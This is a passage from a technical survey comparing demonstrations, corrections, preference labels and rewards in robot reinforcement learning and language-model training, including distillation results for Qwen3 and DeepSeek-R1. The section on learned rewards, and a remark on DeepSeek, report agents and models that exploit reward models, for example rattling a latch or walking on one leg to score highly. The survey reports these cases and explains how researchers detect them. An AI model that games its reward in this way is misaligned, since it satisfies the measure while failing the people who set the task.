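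After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, HIL-SERL succeeded nearly every time on almost all of its tasks, which included assembling a timing belt with two arms and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Imitation policies trained on the same amount of human data succeeded about half as often and took 1.8 times as long per attempt. Learning from reward therefore added a lot to what the robot could learn from human data alone.

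However, corrections can be very effective without a reward. *I3L* (2026) began with cloned policies that averaged 25.6% success over eight tasks. Another 100 demonstrations per task raised this by 32.7 percentage points, while 100 corrections raised it by 68.3 points, to 93.9%. As with DAgger, the corrections covered situations caused by the robot's own mistakes. Some of the success of systems like HIL-SERL therefore probably comes from the corrections, and comparing these systems with plain demonstrations would wrongly attribute that part to the reward.

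A robot can also learn from when a person intervenes. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use the timing of interventions as the only reward signal. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the robot learns to avoid behavior that leads the person to intervene. This can be better than copying the person's correction. For example, if a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, the car shouldn't learn to brake hard, but it should learn to avoid whatever made the braking necessary.

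In simulation, RLIF could learn from an expert that performed badly. On Walker2d, with an expert that achieved about 20% of the reference score, RLIF reached 103%, while DAgger, which copies the expert's actions, reached 12%. But the simulated expert used a separate, more accurate value function to decide when to intervene, so its judgment was much better than its performance. When the expert intervened at random, RLIF scored only 19%. On a physical robot with a real person intervening, RLIF learned to insert a peg with 100% success in 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds of practice.

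Corrections require someone to watch the robot throughout training. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoSERL, a system that replaces that person with rules based on a single recorded demonstration. If the robot strays more than 2 cm from the current part of the demonstrated path, AutoSERL steers it back. If the robot gets stuck near the object, AutoSERL backs it off and replays part of the demonstration. The guidance stops permanently once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten interventions.

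They compared AutoSERL with SERL, a predecessor of HIL-SERL that uses demonstrations without corrections. SERL had 20 demonstrations and the same training time.

| Task | Training time | SERL, 20 demonstrations | AutoSERL, 1 demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 minutes | 20 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Insert a power plug | 8 minutes | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Hang up a roll of correction tape | 25 minutes | 6 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
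| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 minutes | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 minutes | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

AutoSERL also needed no more time than HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. Besides giving the single demonstration, a person has to choose two recovery points on the path and label each attempt as a success or failure. The objects started in the same place every time in these tests, which makes one path a much better guide than if their positions varied. SERL's training stopped when AutoSERL's did, so the zeros don't show how long SERL would have needed.

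None of these comparisons includes an agent trained on the reward alone, so they don't give the usual saving ratio. With a sparse reward, such an agent might practise for days without a single success. For physical robots, it is often more useful to compare different uses of a person's time. HIL-SERL takes up to two and a half hours of training with a person supervising, after the initial recordings. Recording the 410 crate-stacking demonstrations in *SuperSuit* took about 31 hours, and the policy cloned from them succeeded 75% of the time, although the task was different.

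Training in a simulated copy of the robot, with a person helping only when the robot fails, can further reduce the person's time. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), one operator recorded two sets of demonstrations in virtual reality in a single 60-minute session and did not have to supervise the training. The retrained policies succeeded in 83% to 100% of tests on average, even with partial demonstrations that never reached the goal.

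## Learning from preferences instead of rewards

People can give preference labels for a task they can't do themselves, but the agent must still find good behaviour through practice. Preferences should therefore reduce human effort more than they reduce the number of environment steps.

### How the loop works

In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, three processes run at the same time:

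1. The agent practises, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. A program selects pairs of clips from this practice. For each pair, a person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the answers, and the agent carries on with the updated model.

The first pairs of clips come from an agent that moves at random. The program then requests comparisons less and less often but doesn't stop, because the agent keeps reaching situations that no earlier clip showed. The program trains three reward models on different samples of the answers and selects the pairs for which their predictions differ most.

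The formula from the background section that links predicted rewards to a person's choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose each clip lasts 25 steps, and the reward model predicts an average of 0.10 per step for clip 1 and 0.06 for clip 2. The sums are 2.5 and 1.5, so

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + e^1.5) = 12.2 / (12.2 + 4.5) = 0.73

The training loss is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2, so a surprising answer changes the reward model more. If the sums differed by 10 and the person pressed the wrong key, the loss would be 10, and that one mistake could make the reward model much worse. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, so they replace P with 0.9P + 0.05, which limits the loss to about 3.

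The formula depends only on the difference between the sums, so adding the same amount to every predicted reward would not change its result. Christiano and colleagues also removed early endings from their tasks because these can reveal the goal, as they do in Hopper.

### Few judgements but full-length practice

On Atari, people gave 5,500 labels per game while the agent trained for 50 million steps. Each label compares two clips of 25 steps, so people judged at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the agent's total. The labelling took about five hours, whereas the agent's training amounted to 39 days of play. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour cost $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing cost $25, and they concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

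On eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 human labels nearly matched a baseline that used the same algorithm with the true reward, although its learning was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, made by a program that picks the clip with more true reward, the agent did slightly better than the baseline, probably because the reward model also rewards behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, much as a shaped reward does. On Ant, human labels worked better than synthetic ones because people were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

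The results on Atari varied much more:

| Game | Result of learning from preferences, compared with learning from the true reward |
|---|---|
| Enduro | Better with human labels |
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close with 3,300 synthetic labels |
| Seaquest | Close in the end with synthetic labels, but slower |
| Q*bert | Close in the end with synthetic labels, but slower; stuck on the first level with human labels |
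| Space Invaders, Breakout | Worse, though the agent improved a lot |

In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that moves at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely receives a reward. People preferred clips in which the agent came closer to overtaking, which gave it partial credit. Learning from preferences did reduce the practice needed here, but the baseline algorithm was unusually weak on Enduro, and DQN reached comparable scores from the game's own reward.

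Using short clips instead of single frames helps both the person judging them and the reward model. People took nearly as long to judge a single frame as a short clip because they first had to work out what was going on, and with single frames the agent would have needed many more labels to reach the same score. On the robot tasks, fitting the reward model to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to exact scores.

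### What demonstrations and preferences each add

Preferences can't guide an agent to a reward if none of its clips comes close to one. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues addressed this by adding demonstrations in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They cloned a policy from the recordings used for DQfD, then trained it with DQfD's algorithm on a reward model instead of the game score. The agent trained for 50 million steps, with up to 6,800 mostly synthetic labels.

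The table gives scores with all 6,800 labels. In the version with demonstrations, a program added another 1,000 labels by pairing the agent's early clips with clips from the demonstrations and always marking the demonstration as better.

| Game | Preferences only | Demonstrations and preferences | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
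| Private Eye | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Breakout | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations were essential in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent has to explore a long way before it scores. They also helped greatly in Q*bert and Hero. Even a fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, made a clear difference. In Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the person played worse than the trained agents and the imitation term kept training the agent to copy that person's actions.

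With demonstrations and ordinary preference labels, the agent beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and it outplayed the human demonstrator in Pong and Enduro. In Private Eye, adding ordinary labels to imitation made the agent play much worse, and it did well only with the extra labels made from the recorded demonstrations.

In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, demonstrations typically halved the human time required. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,130 labels outscored one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. At 750 labels an hour, the first agent required about 2.9 hours of human work, including 84 minutes of play, and the second required 9.1 hours. Ibarz and colleagues compare scores after a fixed amount of practice, so their results don't give a saving ratio in environment steps.

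The agent trained on the true reward did better in seven of the nine games. Ibarz and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because that agent sees a reward at every step, while the labels cover less than 1% of the steps. Their objection is reasonable when rewards take a lot of effort to measure. When a program computes them automatically, as in a simulator, the agent with the true reward needs no human labels and usually scores higher.

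### Cutting labels and steps

Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that discard old experience, because the reward model keeps changing. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead recalculates every reward in the replay buffer after each update of the reward model, much as DAC does in adversarial imitation. This lets it reuse old experience with the off-policy algorithm SAC.

PEBBLE also begins with a period of exploration that needs no labels. For its first 10,000 steps, the agent earns a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited:

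exploration reward = log(distance from the present state to its k-th nearest neighbour in the buffer)

After early exploration, the first clips people see show varied movements instead of random twitching, which is hard to judge. On a simulated four-legged robot, both this exploration and the recalculated rewards improved learning.

With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on three locomotion tasks. The older method, running on PPO, failed to match PPO even with 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, using between 2,500 and 50,000 labels. At 750 labels an hour, a person would need 67 hours to provide 50,000. PEBBLE needs much less practice than the older method, but this saving comes from an off-policy algorithm that works at least as well with a true reward, so the saving ratio against SAC is still about 1.

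Later methods mostly try to get more out of each label. *SURF* (2022) uses the reward model's high-confidence predictions as labels for extra pairs. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that many labels are wasted on behaviour the agent has already abandoned, and instead collects labels on the current policy's behaviour. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) introduces REED, which also trains part of the reward model to predict what happens after each action. This part can learn from all of the agent's experience, labelled or not.

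To compare these methods, Metcalf and colleagues divided the agent's return by that of SAC trained on the true reward, and averaged the result over training. A score of 1 means the agent learned roughly as well as SAC from the same amount of practice. MRN, another successor of PEBBLE, adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent is learning.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | MRN | REED (better of two versions) |
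|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

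According to the paper's summary, REED does as well with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500. The table supports this in only two cases, against PEBBLE on Quadruped and against SURF on Cheetah. The summary also says that REED reaches 83% of SAC's performance on Quadruped with 50 labels, but the table lists that score for MRN. One version of REED failed completely on the robot-arm tasks. Still, the gains on Walker and Cheetah with 50 labels are large. Almost no method on any task learned faster than SAC did from the true reward.

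### Teachers who make mistakes

Nearly all these experiments use a program that never mislabels a pair. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested how far the results depend on this by simulating six kinds of teacher:

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more true reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
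| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the clips are about equally good |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The myopic teacher reduces the weight of each step by 10% for every step that follows it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about two-thirds of the weight.

PEBBLE and the older PPO version did fairly well with correct labels but often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. On the four-legged robot, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle. A forced choice between two nearly equal clips may teach the reward model a distinction that doesn't matter.

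Methods designed to need few labels can be especially sensitive to wrong ones. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods at five label error rates of up to 30%. On Walker, where a perfect score is about 1,000, PEBBLE averaged 692, MRN 537 and SURF 211. SURF trains its reward model on the model's own confident predictions, which can reinforce errors it has already learned.

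RIME, the paper's own method, averaged 838. It ignores labels that are very unlikely under the reward model and reverses those with a probability below one in a thousand. It still needs more labels as errors increase. With 500 labels, it scored 909 at a 10% error rate and 493 at 30%. Doubling the labels raised the score at 30% to 741.

Real people can make even more errors. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach Hopper to do backflips, and nearly 40% of their labels conflicted with an expert's reward function. If errors were independent of the clips, a label with a 40% error rate would carry only 0.03 bits of information, compared with 0.53 bits at 10%. RIME still learned consecutive backflips from 100 of these labels. The students probably made most of their mistakes on pairs of nearly equal clips, which would do much less harm than random errors.

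### Recent work

Methods from 2025 and 2026 still often build on PEBBLE. *SENIOR* (2025) combines better selection of questions with guided exploration. It treats SAC on the true reward as the upper limit on performance, and aims to approach that limit with fewer labels and less practice than other preference methods. *PB²* (2025) trains a population of agents so that people see more varied behaviour, and tests this on simple navigation tasks with only 4 to 20 questions.

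*Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from a rough reward and uses preferences to learn a correction to it. The rough reward can come from adversarial imitation of 50 demonstrations, so the agent has some guidance before anyone labels a clip. This resembles the extra labels that Ibarz and colleagues made from recordings, which helped most in games where exploration was hard.

Another approach replaces the human labeller with a vision-language model, a program trained on images and text, though the agent still has to practise. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), one baseline calls such a model once for every pair of images, and another calls it twice, first for an analysis and then for a verdict. The paper's own method has the model judge a list of images instead of a pair. The baselines compare single frames, and in Christiano and colleagues' tests, single frames gave much less information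 per label than clips.

Some researchers train agents without practice, using only recorded behaviour and a fixed set of preference labels. *PrefMoE* (2026) tests reward models in this setting with labels from crowdsourced workers, which are more realistic than labels generated by a program. More labels don't always help. In *PAWS* (2026), a weak baseline called DPPO averaged 13% success over ten Meta-World tasks with 50 labels and 14% with 500.

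### A proof that preferences need no extra practice

A label carries less information than a numerical reward, so one might expect the agent to need more practice to make up for it. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that this isn't so under certain conditions. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Their method puts an interface between the person and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps a list of all reward functions that fit the person's answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for an attempt, the interface checks whether the functions on the list give roughly the same difference in reward between that attempt and a fixed reference attempt. If they do, it returns that difference without asking the person. If they don't, it has the person compare the two attempts many times and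 works out the difference from how often each one wins. It then removes the functions that don't fit this result.

The algorithm needs the same number of practice attempts as it would with the true reward. The number of labels is at most about

d² / (α²g²)

Here d measures how complicated the reward function can be, α is the smallest slope of the curve that converts a difference in reward into the probability of a choice, and g is the reward error the algorithm can tolerate. The formula doesn't include the amount of practice, because once the reward functions on the list agree, further practice requires no more labels.

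The proof assumes that the true reward function is on the list from the start, that the algorithm tolerates small errors in the reward, and that the probability curve is known and never flat. The last condition matters because a person who never makes mistakes can be impossible to learn from. Suppose one policy always opens a door halfway, while another opens it fully half the time and otherwise leaves it shut. A perfect judge always prefers fully open to halfway, and halfway to shut. These answers don't show whether halfway is worth more or less than an even chance of fully open or shut, so they can't identify the better policy. If a judge makes more mistakes when two outcomes are closer in value, the error rate shows how far apart they are. Ibarz and colleagues had the same problem on Atari, where rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100.

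The number of labels can still be enormous. In the tiny task used earlier, with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 decisions, the bound for ε = 0.1 is about 2 million attempts. If people compare single actions worth between 0 and 1 point, α is about 0.2 and the bound on labels is about 100 million. If the reward depended on only two features of the situation, the bound on labels would fall to about a million. Both label bounds leave out constants and are far above the 700 labels that were enough for simulated robots, so the theorem is much more informative about how much practice is needed than about how many labels are.

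Wang and colleagues also consider preferences that no reward function can represent, such as when a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No policy is then best in the usual sense, but there is always a randomised policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other. An agent can look for this policy by playing against a copy of itself, with the person's choices deciding which one wins.

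### When the learned reward rises and performance falls

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to the clips that people have judged. The agent searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, and that prediction may be too high. Suppose people have often preferred clips in which the hand turns the latch, but no clip shows it turning the latch repeatedly. The agent may learn to rattle the latch for the whole attempt, which keeps the predicted reward high while the door stays shut.

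Ibarz and colleagues produced this failure deliberately. They took the reward model from their best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning. Its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed. On the other games, the frozen model gave no significant advantage over one that was still learning.

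Continuing to ask for labels usually solves the problem, because the exploit soon appears in the clips and people mark it as bad. When labelling continued, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in score, mostly with labels that contained errors. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting all the labels at the start could produce strange behaviour. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies. This limits how many labels can be saved by collecting them all in advance.

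Continued labelling doesn't help if the labels reward the wrong thing. In Pong and Breakout, Ibarz and colleagues' annotators valued hitting the ball more than scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game score doesn't, and the agent became passive.

An agent can also maximize a written reward without behaving as intended. Lee and colleagues found that an agent trained on the standard reward for Walker earned the maximum score while using only one leg. With 200 labels from a person, they taught it to walk on both.

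Researchers can spot these failures on benchmarks by plotting the true score beside the predicted reward. On a real task without a written reward, the best available check is to have people compare recent clips with older ones. If the predicted reward has risen but people don't prefer the recent clips, the agent is probably exploiting the reward model. Researchers should never use the predicted reward to count steps to a threshold, since an agent can raise it past any threshold without getting better at the task.

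## Demonstrations and rewards in training language models

Developers train language models with demonstrations, rewards and preferences, often using all three on one model. The terms differ from those in robotics, but the concepts correspond closely. A sampled answer is an episode, and each token in it is an action. The state is the question plus the tokens written so far, so one environment step adds one token. A worked solution is a demonstration, and a check on the final answer is a sparse reward. The expert is usually another model, called the teacher, and the learner is called the student.

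Resetting a language model to an earlier state is easy, because it can continue any partial answer. But training it on its own answers still takes compute, since it has to generate them token by token.

### Three ways to train on a maths problem

*Supervised fine-tuning* is behaviour cloning applied to a language model. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each next token in a worked solution. As with behaviour cloning in general, the model can drift from the demonstrated behaviour after an early mistake.

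In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the student writes its own answers and a program checks them, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a prominent example. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) gives each answer the advantage

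advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same number, so even the sensible steps in a wrong answer get −0.58. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the group provides no signal.

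DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero without any worked solutions. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because models tend to exploit them. It later used one to make a successor, R1, more helpful, but added preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

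*On-policy distillation* also has the student write the answer, but a teacher model then scores every token:

score = ln(teacher's probability of the token) − ln(student's probability of the token)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.30. If the student gives it 0.6 and the teacher 0.9, the score is +0.41. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The average score is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher, so its maximum is zero, reached when the two agree. As in DAgger, the expert provides feedback on situations that the learner reached.

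In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a student model was asked how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher gave its lowest scores to the tokens that began the misleading phrases. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the reasoning before it.

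### Feedback on a 1,000-token answer

| Method | Who writes the answer | Feedback on 1,000 tokens | What the feedback measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher or person | 1,000 correct next tokens | Agreement with the demonstration |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | One verdict, worth at most 1 bit | Whether the answer is right |
| On-policy distillation | Student | 1,000 scores | Agreement with the teacher |

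With on-policy distillation, the student can learn where it went wrong from a single answer, without comparing many answers. The teacher doesn't have to generate any text, because one pass through the student's text produces all 1,000 scores. The teacher can also score an unfinished answer.

As with recorded demonstrations, much of this feedback is redundant, because both models can predict most tokens, and those tokens get scores close to zero. The scores also don't depend on whether the answer is right.

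### Qwen3's tenfold saving

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on answers generated by teacher models. They trained one copy further with each method, using only questions about mathematics and programming.

| Test | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
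|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours (hours on one graphics processor) | | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation used a tenth of the GPU hours and scored higher on every test. The runs ended at different scores, so the factor of ten doesn't compare the compute each needed to reach the same score. Distillation probably passed the other run's final score well before using all of its own 1,800 GPU hours, so the ratio of hours needed to reach that score would be above ten.

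Yang and colleagues also report the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 tries. Distillation raised this from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. They take this as a sign that distillation extends the student's reasoning ability, but each year's competition has 30 problems, so each rise is only one more problem solved.

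### Thinking Machines' replication

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the result with Qwen3-8B-Base, the version of the model trained only on general text. Supervised fine-tuning on 400,000 worked solutions brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 gradient steps, using roughly 308,000 sampled answers (four for each of 77,000 questions).

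The main saving reported from this experiment, a factor of 9 to 30, is relative to more supervised fine-tuning. Thinking Machines extended a trend line to estimate that fine-tuning alone would need about 2 million solutions to reach 70%. The factor is 9 if the solutions already exist and 30 if the teacher has to write them. For reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines used Qwen's figure of 17,920 GPU hours instead of doing its own run, and judged that this was about as much compute as fine-tuning on the 2 million solutions.

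Both factors also leave out the first 400,000 solutions, which took more computing than the distillation that followed. The published compute figure for the longer fine-tuning is four times that for the first 400,000, so it seems to cover only the additional 1.6 million. Adding the first stage to both sides of each comparison reduces the factor of 9 to about 3.4 and the factor of 30 to about 4.4.

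In a second, much cleaner comparison, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning for 70 gradient steps, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 steps. Both runs had the same starting point, network and final score, so they can be compared directly. Distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer gradient steps and used 50 to 100 times less compute, because it also worked with shorter answers and fewer of them per step.

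However, the teacher was produced by the 70 steps of reinforcement learning. Including those steps brings the total to nearly 80 and lowers the ratio to about 0.9. This is consistent with Thinking Machines' own interpretation that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, while distillation is a shortcut for passing on a strategy that has already been found.

In another test, the student came close to its teacher's AIME score after practising on a single question, with 5,120 graded answers spread over 20 steps. This reduces the number of different questions needed, but not the amount of practice. The approach works because the student learns the teacher's whole way of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning on one repeated question often leads a model to memorise the final answer.

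### GPU hours, sampled answers and gradient steps

A comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* shows why these units need to be kept apart. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps and fine-tuned another on 800,000 answers generated with R1.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on R1's answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
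| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Reinforcement learning never reached the fine-tuned copy's scores, so the experiment gives no upper limit on how much fine-tuning saves in reaching them. The reinforcement learner wrote 512 answers per step during training, or more than 5 million in all, while the fine-tuned copy wrote none. But the fine-tuned copy didn't need fewer gradient steps. It went through the 800,000 answers two or three times in batches of 64, which took 25,000 to 37,500 steps.

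| Comparison | Answers written by the student | Gradient steps | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3: reinforcement learning against on-policy distillation | Not given | Not given | 17,920 against 1,800 GPU hours |
| Thinking Machines: reinforcement learning against on-policy distillation | Fewer per step with distillation | 70 against fewer than 10 | 50 to 100 times less with distillation |
| DeepSeek: reinforcement learning against fine-tuning | Over 5 million against none | Over 10,000 against 25,000 to 37,500 | Not given |

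The number of sampled answers is the closest equivalent to practice in robotics, although counting tokens would be more exact because answers vary in length. It also largely determines how much computation training takes. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) timed a standard distillation step at 868 seconds. A variant that used three fixed models instead of one took 1,043 seconds, only 20% longer, because generating the student's answers took up most of the time.

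Denser feedback may not fully explain why distillation needs so few steps. In *Learning to Foresee*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared how distillation and reinforcement learning change a network's weights. For the same accuracy, distillation changed the weights less, and the changes settled into their final direction much earlier. When the researchers scaled up the changes from the first 10% of distillation to their final size, the model recovered about 80% of the final reasoning performance. They sped up distillation threefold on average by extrapolating along the current direction. The direction may settle early because the teacher is a fixed target, whereas a reinforcement learner's best available strategy keeps changing as it finds new ones.

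### What the teacher and the base model already know

Distillation needs a good teacher, which must itself be trained. The teachers in Qwen3's pipeline were larger models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the largest teacher's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, including 101,000 for R1-Zero and 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data.

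Whether distillation saves compute overall therefore depends on how many students share a teacher. In the Qwen3 comparison, distillation saved 16,120 GPU hours. If training a teacher took as many GPU hours as R1, and the hours were comparable, about nine such students would be needed to make up for it. DeepSeek released six models distilled from R1. The calculation changes if a company wants the large model for its own sake, as DeepSeek and Qwen's developers did, because it would have trained that model anyway.

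The reinforcement learner also benefited greatly from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. This is behaviour cloning on human writing. Qwen3's pretraining used 36 trillion tokens. R1 used an average of about 8,800 thinking tokens per problem on a set of competition questions. If DeepSeek's 800,000 answers were that long, they would total about 7 billion tokens, roughly a five-thousandth of Qwen3's pretraining text.

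Without pretraining, a language model trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers would almost never earn a reward. A model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has one chance in 10²⁵ of producing a particular five-token answer. R1-Zero began reinforcement learning from a pretrained model that already scored 15.6% on AIME, so it earned rewards from the first step. Experiments on language models therefore compare rewards with demonstrations as ways to continue training after a vast amount of imitation, and don't test learning from reward alone.

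Recent pretraining text may include worked reasoning by other AI models, which would make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is. To test this, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before the first reasoning models. After about 10,000 steps, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its instruction-tuned version. So reinforcement learning can produce a large improvement without such examples, although this model scored far below the larger ones.

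The size of the base model also matters. In DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Small models fine-tuned on R1's answers did much better, and one with 7 billion parameters reached 55.5%. As with robots, demonstrations seem to help partly by letting a learner succeed where it seldom would on its own.

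### When on-policy distillation fails

A student model doesn't always learn more from a better teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the same small student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with two teachers that had broadly similar test scores: Qwen3-4B and a base model of the same size as Qwen3-4B that had been trained by reinforcement learning. The student learned consistently more from the teacher trained by reinforcement learning, whose likely next tokens initially overlapped more with its own. The overlap with Qwen3-4B eventually reached a similar level, but the student's scores with that teacher remained lower.

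The teacher's outputs must also contain something new to the student. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 was of little use as a teacher for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from the same R1 data, even though the larger model scored much higher. Further reinforcement learning made the larger model a considerably better teacher.

Li and colleagues ran distillation in reverse. They took a small model that reinforcement learning had improved and used its own earlier version as the teacher, and the student lost everything it had gained. When they used the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher instead, the student fell to the same level, even though this teacher had scored slightly higher than the student. On-policy distillation makes the student reason like the teacher, which can lower the student's score even when the teacher's is higher.

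Long answers cause a separate problem. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's scores become less reliable further into an answer, and that instability begins in the later tokens and spreads towards the start. A plausible reason is that the teacher is by then continuing a text it would never have written, so it faces unfamiliar states, as a cloned student does. Training can also lengthen the answers, which makes each episode harder to score and means it takes more compute. In one experiment in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), answers grew from about 1,600 tokens to more than 6,700.

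Li and colleagues rescued some failing runs by fine-tuning the student on the teacher's written answers first, or by using questions from the teacher's training. Qwen3 had already used the first method, and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for models that also process images. This supports using both kinds of demonstration, because the written answers bring the student close enough to the teacher for the teacher's scores to be useful.

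### Self-distillation

On-policy distillation usually requires access to the teacher's token probabilities, which companies with closed models seldom provide, and a teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the student. *On-policy self-distillation* meets both requirements by using one model in both roles. The student's prompt contains only the question, while the teacher's also contains a correct solution, so the teacher's token probabilities can indicate which of the student's steps lead towards the solution. This turns a single demonstration into feedback on the student's own attempts.

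The feedback can be misleading, though. In *RLCSD*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) separated tokens with mathematical content from those that mostly reflect style, such as "Wait" and "Therefore". On average, seeing the solution shifted a style token's score by 0.263 and a mathematical token's by 0.083. A model that has seen the solution writes shorter, more confident text, and the student learns to copy this style without having seen the solution itself. The student's answers became shorter during training, which limited its later progress, and with some methods its reward collapsed.

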